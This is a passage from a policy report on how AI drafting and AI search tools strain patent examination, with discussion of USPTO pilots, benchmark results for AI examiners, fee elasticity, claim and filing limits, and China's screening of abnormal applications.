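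The strongest reason to require disclosure is that offices need to know which applications were drafted with AI. A question on the filing form would give an office figures on AI use within weeks. If disclosed AI drafts turned out to have more enablement problems, examiners could check them more closely for those problems. The question would also reach applicants who file without an attorney and never read the guidance, and a false answer would be easier to punish than a careless review of an AI draft. Courts would also have a record if someone later disputed who had conceived an invention.

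One objection to asking applicants whether they used AI is that the answer is irrelevant to the examiner's decision. Whether an invention is new doesn't depend on who wrote the description, and an examiner who distrusted AI drafts might treat a good one unfairly. Another objection is that most applicants will soon give the same answer. Attorneys already use AI to search, edit and draft, and if 95 percent of applicants tick the box, an examiner learns almost nothing from it.

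A rule that subjected applicants who disclosed their use of AI to closer examination would mainly burden people who told the truth, because detectors are too unreliable to prove that a particular applicant lied. In the United States, a disclosure rule could also give infringers a new defence. A court can refuse to enforce a patent if the applicant deliberately hid material information, so defendants would search for any undisclosed use of AI and argue that it was material.

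Cautious attorneys would respond by disclosing everything. If a tenth of US applicants attached chat logs as long as the bird-feeder inventor's 63 pages, and examiners spent a minute on each page, reading them would take about 31 examiners working full time.

Most of these objections apply to disclosure that has legal consequences or requires applicants to hand over their logs. They are much weaker against a short question used only for statistics, especially if it asks who reviewed the draft as well as whether AI wrote it. An office would learn far more from "AI wrote it and nobody with patent training checked it" than from "AI was used". Some applicants would still lie, but they would have little to gain, and an office could check the reported total with a detector.

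## Can AI tools help examiners keep up?

AI search tools can find relevant documents in seconds. US examiners have had them since 2021, but the US patent office has not yet shown how many hours they save. In recent tests, the best AI models usually reached the same decision as the examiner but missed most of the documents the examiner had relied on.

### How AI search works

The office has to classify an application before anyone searches for prior art. The US and European offices share a scheme in which each symbol stands for a narrow subject. For example, A23G 9/086 is for machines that make ice cream in batches in a rotating container. A single application may need dozens of symbols, which AI can assign from the text. In the United States, the symbols that cover what the applicant claims determine which examiner gets the case and how many hours the examiner has for it, so a classification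 error can affect the rest of the examination.

The traditional way to search is by keyword. An examiner who types "lid AND vent AND bimetal" gets every document that contains all three words, but misses a patent that calls the strip a "thermally responsive laminate". Vector search gets around this by comparing meanings. A language model turns each document into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and texts about similar things get similar lists. The search tool then ranks the whole collection by how closely each vector matches the vector of the new application:

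similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The tool calculates a · b by multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding up the results. The length of vector a, written |a|, is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Two vectors that point in the same direction score 1. The table uses made-up vectors of only three numbers each for the cup inventor's application and three older documents.

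| Document | Moved by heat | Vents | Drinking vessels | Similarity to the application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup application | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Saucepan with a bimetal valve | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Oven thermostat | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Cup with a thumb-operated vent | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |

The search finds the saucepan, which an examiner looking only at cups might have missed. But it ranks the oven thermostat above the thumb-operated cup, even though the examiner needs the cup for an obviousness rejection. Overall similarity is only a rough guide to whether earlier documents disclose particular elements of a claim, which is what matters in patent law.

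A language model can also help with that by splitting claim 1 into its elements and looking for a passage that discloses each one. It puts the results in a table that lawyers call a claim chart. For the cup, the chart would match the vent to the thumb-operated cup and the strip to the saucepan, but would have no passage for opening below 60°C.

Machines can save examiners the most time on classification, ranking and a first claim chart, because examiners can check the results against the documents fairly quickly. It is much harder to check whether a lid designer would have thought of reversing a saucepan valve that opens on heating, or whether the specification teaches enough to build the cup. A model can write a fluent argument for either answer, but the examiner has to redo most of the thinking to know whether the argument is right.

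### What the US office uses

The US patent office released a search tool called More Like This Document in October 2021. The examiner picks a useful document, and the tool finds others like it. Similarity Search followed in September 2022 and works from text in the application, such as the abstract. Osha Attorneys' *AI Use at the USPTO* points out that Similarity Search ignores the drawings, which often explain a mechanical invention better than the text.

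DesignVision, launched in July 2025, searches by image. It covers more than 80 databases, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2025). But it is for design patents, which protect how a product looks. It could help with an application for the shape of the cup, but not with one for the mechanism in its lid.

The USPTO had spent about $71.5 million on its patent search AI by July 2024 without finding out whether it worked, according to the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *USPTO Should Improve Governance to Promote Effective Oversight* (2025). The office counted how many examiners used the tool, but did not measure whether their searches improved. An official told the auditors that success had broadly meant releasing the tool. An early plan for the classification tool limited the share of documents needing correction to "X%", and the office never replaced the X with a number.

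The auditors also surveyed examiners. Among those who had used the search features, 40 percent were satisfied with More Like This Document and 36 percent with Similarity Search. Only 1,822 of 8,805 examiners completed the survey, and dissatisfied examiners may have been more likely to respond, so actual satisfaction could be higher.

The office has been slower to let examiners use generative AI. Snell & Wilmer's *Inside the USPTO's AI Rollout* (2026) reports that the office gave supervisors a tool in the summer of 2025, but that examiners still couldn't use generative AI for official examination at the end of April 2026. The office planned small trials over the following year in which AI would outline the scope of claims, summarise inventions and match claims to passages in the prior art. Officials promised not to expand these tools without clear evidence of better quality, which the office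 never collected for Similarity Search. They would look at the time saved, the clarity of first actions and the number of requests for continued examination.

*USPTO has over 20 AI capabilities with more coming, CIO says* (Will, 2026) reports that by September an AI plugin had summarised more than 100,000 applications for examiners, and that Scout, the office's language-model platform, had over 7,000 users. The number summarised is equivalent to about a fifth of a year's new applications. These figures, too, measure use, not how much reading the summaries replaced or how often they left out something important.

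### The ASAP! pilot

In October 2025 the USPTO began the Artificial Intelligence Search Automated Pilot Program (ASAP!), which sent some applicants the results of an AI search before an examiner had looked at their case. The tool used an application's classification, claims, abstract and specification to search US and foreign patent documents, and the applicant received a ranked list of up to ten. The USPTO's *Artificial Intelligence Search Automated Pilot Program* explains that applicants did not have to reply. They could narrow their claims, postpone examination, or abandon the application and get back the search fee and any fees for extra claims. The examiner would later consider the list but didn't have to cite anything on it.

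Few applicants wanted the list. The office first aimed for at least 1,600 applications, then in March 2026 raised the target to 3,200 and waived the petition fee, which IPWatchdog puts at $450. In April it extended the deadline to 1 June "to obtain more information to evaluate the effectiveness of the program" (USPTO, 2026).

The figures of 169 petitions and 76 grants are probably not final. IPWatchdog's *USPTO Pushes for More ASAP! Search Pilot Participants with Extended Deadline* (2026) took them from the office's own page, last updated on 16 April, more than six weeks before the deadline. Osha Attorneys' *ASAP!* (2026) gives the same figures in an account of the March changes, so the office's count may already have been out of date. The other 93 petitions were not necessarily refused, because the office decided each petition only after the initial processing of the application. Still,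 169 petitions would fill only about 5 percent of the places, and only a very large late rush could have filled the rest.

The conditions probably deterred some applicants. They had to petition on the day they filed, and the list went into the application's file, which the public can read after publication. An attorney might not want a future opponent to see ten documents that the office's own software identified as relevant. S&P Global (2025) found patent attorneys worried that the efficiency gains would reduce transparency.

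The lists may also have been poor. An anonymous attorney who commented on IPWatchdog's article had hoped to avoid one or two rejections by amending early. But the attorney found three of the ten documents "at best tangentially relevant" and thought the other seven could not support a reasonable rejection. This complaint is unverified and concerns a single application, although it fits the low satisfaction in the 2025 survey.

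The office doesn't seem to have published an evaluation, and it is too early for a full one. Applications filed during the pilot will mostly get their first actions between about August 2027 and spring 2028, if they wait the usual 22 months. Even then, 76 cases would be too few to detect a modest benefit. If examiners normally allow 15 percent of applications at the first action, chance alone could easily move that figure by 8 percentage points in either direction with 76 cases, compared with about 1 point with 3,200. Applicants who volunteer for an early search may also be more careful than average, so the office would need to compare them with similar applicants who didn't take part.

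### The European approach

The European Patent Office plans to use AI throughout the patent-granting process, but examiners will still make every decision. It discussed this "human-centric" approach and its Quality Action Plan 2026 with about 60 representatives of industry and the patent profession, the Korean newspaper *Electronic Times* reported in July 2026. The office also promised to keep investing in its examiners' skills. The US office has cut training while expanding AI search, which seems riskier because examiners need to know a field well to notice what a search has missed.

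The European plan states principles but has no published figures on hours saved or documents found. Its value will depend on whether examiners get enough time to disagree with the software's results.

### How well can current models examine?

*Novel or Not?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on current models. It tested AI agents on 1,000 real US applications as originally filed. Each agent could search about 1 million patents and 52,000 scientific papers by keyword or by vector, open promising documents, and write a first action. The agents could see only documents older than the application. The researchers compared the results with the real examiner's decision and citations.

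| Model | Same decision as the examiner | Examiner's documents it found | Examiner's documents it opened | Examiner's documents it cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.0% | 48.7% | 35.6% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 85.6% | 41.4% | 30.1% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.9% | 44.1% | 26.8% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 87.6% | 35.5% | 21.8% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69.7% | 23.2% | 12.1% | 12.0% |

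The scores in the first column are less impressive than they look, because most first actions are rejections and a program that rejected everything without searching would probably score well too. Qwen3.6-27B agreed with examiners slightly more often than Claude Opus 5 did, but it found far fewer of the documents that examiners cited. The models also often chose different legal grounds from the examiner. Claude Opus 5 scored 56.9 out of 100 for agreement on those grounds. The benchmark has no separate score for inventive step, the hardest judgement.

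The low citation figures may understate the models' performance, because an examiner cites only a few documents that are good enough, and a model may find others that work just as well. In other ways the test was easier than the real job. The researchers made sure that the collection included every document the examiner had cited, and it was much smaller than a real collection. The US office alone has granted more than 12 million patents. Anthropic has released stronger models since the test.

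Many of the documents that were missed had appeared in the search results. Claude Opus 5's search results included about half of the examiner's documents, but it cited only a third. In one case, an agent found the right document and never opened it. An experienced examiner reading the same list might have spotted it, so the tool could be more useful to a human than its decisions suggest.

Wang and colleagues also tested search methods without an agent. The top ten results from the best vector method included 22.7 percent of the patents that examiners had cited, compared with 12.8 percent for a standard keyword method. Examiners cited about three patents per application, so the best method's top ten would contain fewer than one of them on average. The test did not include the US office's tool, ASAP!, but the results make the anonymous attorney's disappointment with it less surprising.

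After training on about 3,000 good examples of AI-run searches, the small Qwen3.5-4B model found 38.7 percent of the examiner's documents, up from 23.2 percent. Patent offices, like law firms, may prefer small models that they can run on their own computers.

Earlier benchmarks mostly skipped the search. Wang and colleagues note that models chose from eight documents in one benchmark and were given ten in another, *PatRe* (2026). *PatRe* concluded that language models aren't good enough to examine patents on their own. When they wrote rejections, they often failed to explain how a part in an older document did the same job as a part of the claimed invention, and used standard legal phrases instead. They were better at writing the applicant's reply and good at spotting flaws in a rejection. If that holds for newer models, AI may currently help applicants argue with examiners more than it helps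 examiners write rejections. *PatentAgentBench* (2026) covers both applicants' and examiners' work, with tests of novelty search, claim charts, drafting and replies to examiners.

### A search report for every applicant

In October 2025 Borella proposed AI-First Triage, a compulsory and free AI search for every new US application. Within a few weeks of filing, the applicant would get a report that matched each element of the claims to passages in the prior art, without any legal reasoning. The applicant would then have two months to get into a faster queue by narrowing at least one independent claim, or could do nothing and stay in the normal queue. In both cases a human examiner would write the next action and could ignore the AI's results.

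The plan would save the most work when an applicant gave up after seeing the report. If 5 percent of applicants did so, that would free the time of about 370 grade 12 examiners, assuming 25 hours per case. Narrower claims might also mean fewer requests for continued examination. But the faster queue wouldn't add capacity. If nearly everyone narrowed a claim to join it, it would be as slow as the present one.

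Borella admits that a poor search would put applicants in a difficult position. Suppose the cup inventor claims a vent moved by any heat-sensitive part, and the report cites an irrelevant boiler valve. She can either wait longer or narrow the claim to a bimetal strip to get into the faster queue. If a rival later sells a lid with a wax plug, the rival can argue that she gave up coverage of other heat-sensitive parts when she amended. Borella suggests that she could amend without giving any reason except that she wanted to speed up examination. That may help a little, but it seems unfair to make her take the risk because of a document that a human examiner would have ignored.

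Applicants could also exploit the plan by claiming far too much at first, then giving up what they never expected to keep. Borella's remedy would make the examiner's first action final if the applicant ignored the report and the rejection relied only on documents in it. But applicants using this trick would avoid that penalty because they would have amended their claims, so the remedy would make the trick more attractive.

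Cheap drafting makes the problem worse. A company with 36 machine-written applications could have a model narrow all 36 claim sets in an afternoon. A careful inventor might pay an attorney $572 for two hours on the report, at the rate used earlier. If every applicant did that, the total would be about $270 million a year. A commenter on Borella's article, signing as "Examiner", doubted the basic assumption, arguing that applicants often know the prior art perfectly well and file absurdly broad claims anyway.

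A voluntary report without the faster queue would avoid most of these problems, but ASAP! was similar and attracted few applicants. Sending the report to everyone without asking for a response might work better. Applicants could ignore it without penalty, and the office could compare the AI's list with the examiner's in hundreds of thousands of cases.

### Should AI draft the first action?

The US office is considering tools that do more than search. According to Crowell & Moring's *AI Innovation*, the office has asked vendors for products that write search reports and draft office actions. Its chief information officer mentioned drafting again in September 2026. The features described at the April webinar included suggesting combinations of documents and drafting the argument that an invention is obvious. The examiner would remain the author of record and could trace every suggestion to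 its source.

Overloaded examiners have an incentive to grant doubtful patents because a sound rejection takes much longer to write than an allowance. AI tools that help draft rejections could weaken that incentive by removing most of the extra time.

The danger is that examiners will sign bad drafts. A tool that retrieves documents from the office's own database is unlikely to cite a nonexistent patent and more likely to cite a real passage that doesn't support the point. A link to the passage makes this easier to catch, but the examiner still has to read the surrounding text. For example, a draft could accurately quote the saucepan patent's statement that the strip opens a valve without mentioning that the valve opens on heating.

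There is little direct evidence on whether examiners defer to AI. Osha Attorneys describes an apparent surge in obviousness rejections that combine five or more documents and suggests that examiners may be relying too heavily on Similarity Search's ranked lists. This evidence is anecdotal, and rushed examiners might combine as many documents after a keyword search.

There is better evidence from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the most experienced graded about 45 percent correctly and the least experienced about 20 percent. Patent examiners may do better because they have hours for each case, while radiologists have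 minutes. But experience only partly protected the radiologists, so patent offices have reason to test examiners with deliberately faulty drafts before relying on this kind of tool.

Applicants' right to a reasoned decision from a human depends heavily on how much time the examiner has. Under the older production rules, a grade 15 examiner in a 25-hour field has about 11 hours for the first action. If the office supplied an AI draft and cut that to eight hours, the examiner could still search independently and disagree with the draft. With only two hours, the draft would in practice become the decision in most cases, even though an examiner signed it.

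Confidentiality is easier to manage. US law requires the patent office to keep applications secret before publication, and the office says its search tools have safeguards to protect that secrecy. Scout offers models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so protection for unpublished inventions will depend on where those models run and what data the contracts allow the companies to keep.

### Writing around the search tool

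Applicants can also adapt their drafts to the tool that will search for prior art. They can do this honestly, as Troutman Pepper Locke recommends, by running a good search before filing and writing claims that avoid what it finds, which saves everyone time.

A dishonest applicant could keep the claims broad and change only the words. US law lets applicants define their own terms, so the cup inventor could call her lid a "closure assembly" and her strip a "differential-expansion actuator". She could ask a model for 100 versions of the text, run a similarity search on each, and file the one in which the saucepan patent ranks lowest. She wouldn't need the office's software, since several good vector models are free to download and might behave similarly.

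Prithwiraj Choudhury, Evan Starr and Rajshree Agarwal studied this weakness in one of the few experiments on AI search in patent examination, reported in *Machine Learning and Human Capital Complementarities* (2020). Participants who were not examiners assessed patent claims with either a machine-learning tool or an ordinary keyword search, and some also received expert guidance. The machine-learning tool favoured documents whose wording resembled the claim, so people needed knowledge of the field to find the most relevant prior art when the applicant's text was incomplete or misleading. Newer models recognise paraphrases much better, so simple word-swapping should be less effective. But applicants can now use the same models to test their drafts, which wasn't practical in 2020.

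An office could make this harder by using several search methods at once. Wang and colleagues found that combining keyword and vector search generally worked better than using either alone. The office could also have a model rewrite each claim in plain language before searching, turning the "differential-expansion actuator" back into a bimetal strip. Keeping the search tool secret would also help, but the Inspector General has criticised the US office for not releasing its AI search features, because US law requires it to make its search systems available to the public. Honest inventors would benefit from that access, and a determined applicant can find a substitute for the office's tool anyway.

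### Would faster search shorten the queue?

The benefit depends on how much of an examiner's time goes on searching:

gain in capacity = 1 ÷ (1 − share of time spent searching × share of search time saved) − 1

The table assumes that searching takes up either 25 or 40 percent of the hours for a case.

| Search time saved | Gain if search is 25% of the work | Gain if search is 40% of the work |
|---|---|---|
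| 25% | 7% | 11% |
| 50% | 14% | 25% |
| 75% | 23% | 43% |

A tool that halved search time could let a patent office absorb a 10 percent rise in filings. The office would lose part of that gain if machine-generated publications gave examiners more to read, and it would lose the rest if it used the remaining saved hours to clear old cases. If every saved hour went towards higher quotas, examiners would have no extra time to make better decisions.

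Barry Schindler, the acting commissioner for patents, is more ambitious. In October 2026, he said AI agents "can shorten that [review process] to one year" (Graham, 2026, *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*). If that means the average wait from filing to final decision, the backlog would have to fall from about 756,000 applications to about 250,000, because the exchange after the first action takes nearly six months on average. To get there in three years, the office would have to increase its output by about a quarter and keep it there. That is possible, but only if the whole office achieves savings near the middle or bottom of the table, filings don't rise, and the extra work doesn't drive more examiners away.

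GAO found that the backlog has fallen but the wait for a final decision has grown. Those totals don't show how much AI search contributed, because the office also raised examiners' quotas, but they suggest that search was not the only cause of delay.

The later stages of examination may become the main constraint, because faster first actions bring more replies from applicants. The examiner has to judge whether each new argument is right, usually with far less time than for the first action. A new search can help if the applicant has changed the claims, but not if the applicant argues that putting a saucepan valve in a cup would not have been obvious.

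Schindler expects agents to shorten the process partly "because you can pick up the phone and have conversations". Such calls could be a good use of the time AI saves, but the office now limits the credit examiners get for them.

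## Which changes to fees and filing rules could limit the load?

Patent offices can also try to reduce the number of applications. The simplest way is to raise the filing fee. Machine drafting makes this a stronger deterrent to mass filers because the fee is now most of their up-front cost, but it is also most of the cost for poor inventors who draft with a chatbot. Charges that rise with the number of applications an applicant files would do less harm than a higher fee for everyone, although a company with many employees could avoid much of the extra cost.

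### How strongly do applicants respond to fees?

Economists measure how filings respond to fees with an elasticity, the percentage change in filings divided by the percentage change in the fee. USPTO's *Setting and Adjusting Patent Fees during Fiscal Year 2020* estimates an elasticity of −0.16 for filing, search and examination fees, so a 10 percent increase would cut applications by about 1.6 percent. The office used data from 2001 to 2018, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.27 to −0.06. De Rassenfosse and Van Pottelsberghe (2012) found a stronger response, about −0.30, across the European, US and Japanese offices.

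With a constant elasticity:

new filings = old filings × (new fee ÷ old fee)^elasticity

The table shows how high a large company's $2,000 fee would have to rise to bring US filings back down if machine drafting increased them by 10 percent.

| Estimate | Elasticity | Fee needed |
|---|---|---|
| US office, weakest response in its range | −0.06 | $9,800 |
| US office, central estimate | −0.16 | $3,630 |
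| US office, strongest response in its range | −0.27 | $2,850 |
| Three-office study | −0.30 | $2,750 |

These estimates come from years when the attorney's bill was much larger than the official fee. Doubling the fee adds only a sixth to the cost of a $12,000 attorney-drafted application, but it almost doubles the cost of an unreviewed AI draft. If applicants respond to the total cost, an elasticity of −0.16 with respect to the fee implies one of about −0.96 with respect to the total. Doubling the fee would then cut attorney-drafted filings by 14 percent and unreviewed AI filings by 48 percent.

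The second figure is probably too high. By the same arithmetic, filings would rise more than fivefold if every applicant switched from an attorney to an unreviewed draft. US filings have barely grown, but this isn't a fair test yet because most applicants haven't switched.

Higher fees seem to deter some low-quality applications. In *Are Patent Fees Effective at Weeding Out Low-Quality Patents*, de Rassenfosse and Jaffe (2017) found that the large US fee increase of 1982 removed about 10 percent of the patents in the lowest-quality tenth, or 1 percent of all patents. The effect was concentrated in companies with more than 20 patents, which have more marginal ideas to drop than someone with one invention.

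However, Kappos told Congress that changing US patent fees generally takes about two years, which gives applicants plenty of time to file before an increase. The patent office's authority to set its own fees also expires on 12 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again, according to IPWatchdog's *Issa Hesitant to Renew USPTO Fee-Setting Authority Amid PTAB Changes* (2026).

US law also allows the patent office to set fees only to recover its total costs, so a large increase in filing fees would require cuts to other fees. If the office cut maintenance fees, a patent thicket would cost more to build but less to keep. *Letter to Commerce and USPTO on Patent Tax Proposal* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2025) invoked the same limit against a proposed tax on the value of patents. Such a tax would do little to stop mass filing, because most patents in a thicket are worth little individually.

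Economists disagree about whether applicants should pay more at the start. Melissa Wasserman told the House hearing in September 2026 that relying on fees from granted patents could lead an office to grant more of them when money is short. She suggested considering higher fees before allowance, with discounts for small applicants. De Rassenfosse and Jaffe support the present fee structure in USPTO's *Unleashing American Innovators Act of 2022 Fee Study Summary Report* (2024). They argue that examiners don't base decisions on the office's finances, and that inventors can judge an idea's value better later. The second argument is convincing for the cup inventor but much weaker for a company that files 300 variants and already knows which few it cares about.

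### Could small inventors afford higher fees?

Small applicants are already less likely to get a patent for the fees they pay. Patently-O's *Large Entities Achieve Double the Patent Allowance Rate of Micro Entities* covers published US applications that became patents or were abandoned between 1 and 27 January 2026. Large entities obtained patents in 80 percent of cases, small entities in 61 percent and micro entities in 40 percent.

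The gap doesn't prove that examiners treat small applicants unfairly, or that their inventions are worse. A micro entity that runs out of money after a rejection counts as a failure, just like one whose invention wasn't new. Large companies can also pay for better attorneys and more rounds of examination. The sample covers less than a month and leaves out unpublished applications, and most of the cases were probably too old to show how AI-drafted applications will fare.

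Dividing the cost of an application by the chance of success gives a rough cost per patent obtained:

| Applicant | Official fees up front | Cost per patent with a $10,000 attorney | Cost per patent with a $20 AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $2,000 | $15,000 | $2,525 |
| Small | $730 | $17,600 | $1,230 |
| Micro | $400 | $26,000 | $1,050 |

Despite the 80 percent fee discount, a micro entity that hires an attorney pays far more per patent than a large company does. If success rates stayed the same, AI drafting would let the micro entity pay less per patent than the large company. But inventors who file unchecked drafts might well succeed less often.

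*The Effect of Application Fees on Entry into Patenting* (de Rassenfosse and Jaffe, 2025) found that US fee reforms in 2004, 2013 and 2022 had at most a limited effect on entry by newcomers, defined as applicants who hadn't filed for at least three or five years. The 2013 reform raised fees by 37 percent for small entities and cut them by 25 percent for the new micro category, while the 2022 reform cut fees by 20 percent for both groups. The USPTO, which funded the study, says attorneys and other outside costs, typically over $10,000, are a bigger obstacle.

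That finding may not last. The fee is about 95 percent of what a micro entity spends to file an application that AI drafted for $20. If the office charged the full average cost of examination, which was $5,780 in fiscal 2022, a micro entity would pay $1,156 after its discount, nearly three times the current fee.

Fee discounts also help some applicants who don't need them. The main test for a small business is whether it has 500 employees or fewer, and many highly profitable companies pass. A rich company with 50 employees could legally file 300 applications for $219,000 instead of $600,000. De Rassenfosse and Jaffe suggest reconsidering the eligibility criteria. A limit on revenue would exclude such companies without raising fees for applicants with little revenue.

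The USPTO has concentrated on applicants who falsely claim fee discounts. Its *Reminder* warns of fines of at least three times the underpayment for applicants who can't show that they made an honest mistake. The office has collected more than $140,000 since January 2026. A large company that wrongly pays the small-entity fee saves $1,270 and risks a fine of at least $3,810, so the total equals the minimum fines on only about 37 such applications. If applicants who are caught must also pay the missing fee, false claims are profitable unless the office catches about one in four. The checks also add record-keeping for honest applicants.

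### Charging more for each extra application

A better approach would be to charge the normal fees for an inventor's first few applications in a year, say five, and $5,780 for each one after that. The cup inventor would pay nothing extra for one application. A large company that named the same inventor on 300 applications in a year would pay about $1.7 million instead of $600,000.

The company could avoid the surcharge by naming 60 employees on five applications each. This would be legal only if each employee had conceived the inventions they were named on, but offices seldom check. Counting by company would be even easier to evade, because the filer could set up subsidiaries and US law doesn't require owners to reveal themselves to the office. De Rassenfosse and Jaffe had to develop machine-learning software to work out which applicants were the same organisation. A count by inventor that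 covered provisionals would still have caught Nuwey, whose 158 Australian provisionals all named one person.

Some existing surcharges encourage the wrong response, which is to split an invention across several applications. Brinckerhoff's *USPTO Publishes Final Fees for 2025* explains that the US fee for each claim beyond 20 doubled to $200 in January 2025. Twenty extra claims therefore cost a large company $4,000, while a second application with 20 claims costs $2,000. Attorney fees used to make splitting expensive. Machine drafting reduces that upfront cost, although each resulting patent has its own issue and maintenance fees.

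Applicants respond to claim fees. When these fees rose by about 15 percent in 2011, the USPTO estimated an elasticity of −0.62 for paying for extra independent claims and −0.23 for extra claims of any kind. But these estimates don't show how many of the omitted claims applicants filed in other applications.

Continuations drove a 100 percent rise in continuing applications between fiscal 2010 and 2022, and the office has also added a surcharge for them. According to IPWatchdog's *USPTO’s Final Rule on FY 2025 Patent Fees Drops Divisive Proposals* (2024), the surcharge applies only to continuations filed more than six or nine years after the earliest benefit date. A company could use AI to write dozens of continuations and file them in the first five years without paying it.

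### Limiting claims and applications

An office could also limit what people file. In October 2025 the USPTO began testing voluntary limits in its *Streamlined Claim Set Pilot Program* (2025), which offered a faster first action to applications with one independent claim and no more than ten claims in total. Applicants had to stay within those limits until the case ended. Only applications filed before the pilot began could join, which kept people from filing new ones just to be examined sooner. Continuations were excluded, and nobody could be named as an inventor on more than four applications in the programme.

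The pilot was due to close by 27 October 2026, after taking about 200 applications in each technology centre. The office planned to measure the effects on delay and quality, but it doesn't seem to have published results. Volunteers may have had simpler inventions than other applicants, so quick decisions wouldn't prove that the limit saved time.

Cutting the number of independent claims in an application from three to one would save an examiner some work, but it wouldn't stop a company from filing three applications with one independent claim each. It might also hurt an honest inventor who needs separate claims for a product, how it is made and how it is used.

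In 2007 the USPTO tried to restrict continuations and to require applicants with more than five independent claims, or more than 25 claims in total, to supply their own search and analysis. An inventor and the drug company GlaxoSmithKline sued, and a federal judge blocked the rules the day before they were due to take effect. The office withdrew them in 2009. A firm cap on applications would probably need a new law from Congress.

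### Examining only what someone asks for

Japan and Australia examine an application only when someone asks. If the United States did the same and 10 percent of applicants never asked, examiners would have about 47,500 fewer cases a year, enough to offset a 10 percent rise in filings. The reduction might be much larger for amateur filings, which in Australia often lapse at this stage.

Letting applicants delay examination would help a small inventor, who could find out whether her invention sells before paying for examination. It would also let a mass filer leave its competitors unsure which applications will become patents, as SoftBank can in Japan. A shorter deadline for requesting examination reduces that uncertainty but gives inventors less time to drop bad ideas. Japan also lets competitors request examination, but they have to pay for it.

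### Deeper examination for applicants who pay

In *What to Do About Bad Patents?* (2005), Mark Lemley, Douglas Lichtman and Bhaven Sampat proposed letting applicants pay for a much more thorough examination. A patent that passed would be "gold-plated", meaning hard to challenge in court. Other patents would get a lighter examination and little or no presumption of validity. Applicants often know which inventions matter when the office doesn't, and their willingness to pay would show the office which ones do.

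If 10 percent of applicants paid for 60 hours of examination and everyone else got 15, the average would be 19.5 hours, compared with 25 in a typical field now. The office could then handle more applications while examining the important ones better. But Frakes and Wasserman's findings suggest that examiners with only 15 hours would grant more bad patents.

A mass filer would seek thorough examination for perhaps five of its 300 patents and leave the other 295 with light examination. Those 295 would be less of a threat in court, but the flask maker would still have to read them and might be unable to afford a challenge, even under easier rules. Morgan Reed, who represents small and mid-sized technology companies, told the House hearing that the US office's growing refusal to review granted patents already leaves such companies exposed, and that generative AI could make this worse.

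The plan could also hurt small inventors, because investors might treat a patent without gold plating as worthless. A generous discount would help, but someone else would have to cover the rest of the cost of those 60 hours. Congress would also have to change the law, because the Supreme Court confirmed in 2011 that a challenger must prove any US patent invalid by clear and convincing evidence.

### Prior art from competitors

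Since 2012, anyone has been able to send the US patent office documents that count against a pending application, with a short explanation of each. Competitors sometimes know about an old product that an examiner would not find. A flask maker, for example, could save the examiner hours by sending in a 1970s catalogue from its storeroom that shows a similar flask.

Most companies have little reason to make these submissions on a large scale. If finding and explaining one good document takes two hours of attorney time, covering 300 applications would cost about $172,000, and every other flask maker would benefit without paying. A mass filer can add applications faster than its competitors can answer them. AI can also draft the submissions, but a large company could then file dozens of doubtful documents against the cup inventor's single application, and the examiner would have to consider them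 all.

### China's rules against abnormal applications

China has gone furthest in policing mass filing. The 2017 revision of its 2007 rules already covered randomly generated applications, according to China Justice Observer's *Several Provisions on Regulating Patent Application (2017)*. Guidelines of 26 May 2023 list several kinds of "abnormal" application, including groups of inventions "randomly generated mainly by using computer programs or other technologies". Schwegman's *China’s National Intellectual Property Administration Releases “Guidelines for the Determination...”* translates the main passages. The current rules, issued in December 2023 and in force since 20 January 2024, keep this category.

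The Chinese rules also cover simple combinations of known features and inventions that obviously exceed the applicant's research capacity, so they can apply even when a good language model's output, such as the 36 cup lids, is not really random. Officials can therefore act against a suspicious group of applications without proving that AI wrote them. Mondaq's *What Are Abnormal/Junk Patent Applications* also lists unnecessarily narrow claims, which applicants use to get a worthless patent past an examiner.

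When the office suspects that an application is abnormal, a special group of examiners investigates. The office sends its preliminary opinion to local officials, who contact the applicant or their agent. The applicant can withdraw the application or reply with evidence. Under the current rules, applicants can lose fee discounts, be made to repay subsidies and be fined up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000).

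National Law Review's *China's National Intellectual Property Administration Issues Notice* reports that China's patent office judged about 815,000 applications irregular in 2021, more than one and a half times the number of new applications the US office receives in a year. The Chinese office said that applicants had withdrawn over 90 percent of the applications in the earlier batches.

It is harder to tell whether the rules reduced new filings, because the tougher screening began in spring 2021, while China was ending its subsidies. Local governments had been paying people to apply, and Li (2012), cited by de Rassenfosse and Jaffe, found that these payments were a major cause of China's boom in applications. In January 2021 the national patent office told local governments to stop subsidising applications by the end of June and to phase out rewards for granted patents by 2025.

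The screening caused most of the withdrawals, since people had already filed those applications. Either policy could have caused any fall in new filings. But applications for full invention patents rose from about 1.59 million in 2021 to 1.8 million in 2024, according to WIPO. Grants of utility models, a cheaper right with lighter examination, fell from 3.1 million in 2021 to 2.1 million in 2023, but the office had also begun examining them more strictly. Comparing provinces that ended their subsidies at different times might separate the effects.

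Ending subsidies wouldn't stop a company that files to block its competitors, so other countries could learn from the screening instead. Such a company might spread its applications over time or among affiliates. The guidelines list both tactics, but officials have to notice that the applications are connected.

Small inventors are more likely than large companies to come under suspicion when China screens patent applications. Since 2022 the Chinese patent office has kept a list of approved applicants whose filings get less screening, and it chooses them partly for their research capacity. A large technology group could easily qualify. An inventor who designs cups at home with an AI system might look suspicious if she filed ten good designs in a month, because she has no laboratory or research staff. Any country that copies these rules should judge the applications first and treat the applicant's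 size as weak evidence.

### Should AI raise the standard for inventive step?

In *Everything Is Obvious* (2019), the law professor Ryan Abbott proposes changing the test for inventive step. He argues that because skilled people use the normal tools of their trade, once AI becomes one of those tools, an invention should be patentable only if it would not be obvious to a skilled person using AI. If machines later do the inventing routinely in a field, the standard should become what would be obvious to such a machine. Fewer inventions would qualify as the machines improve.

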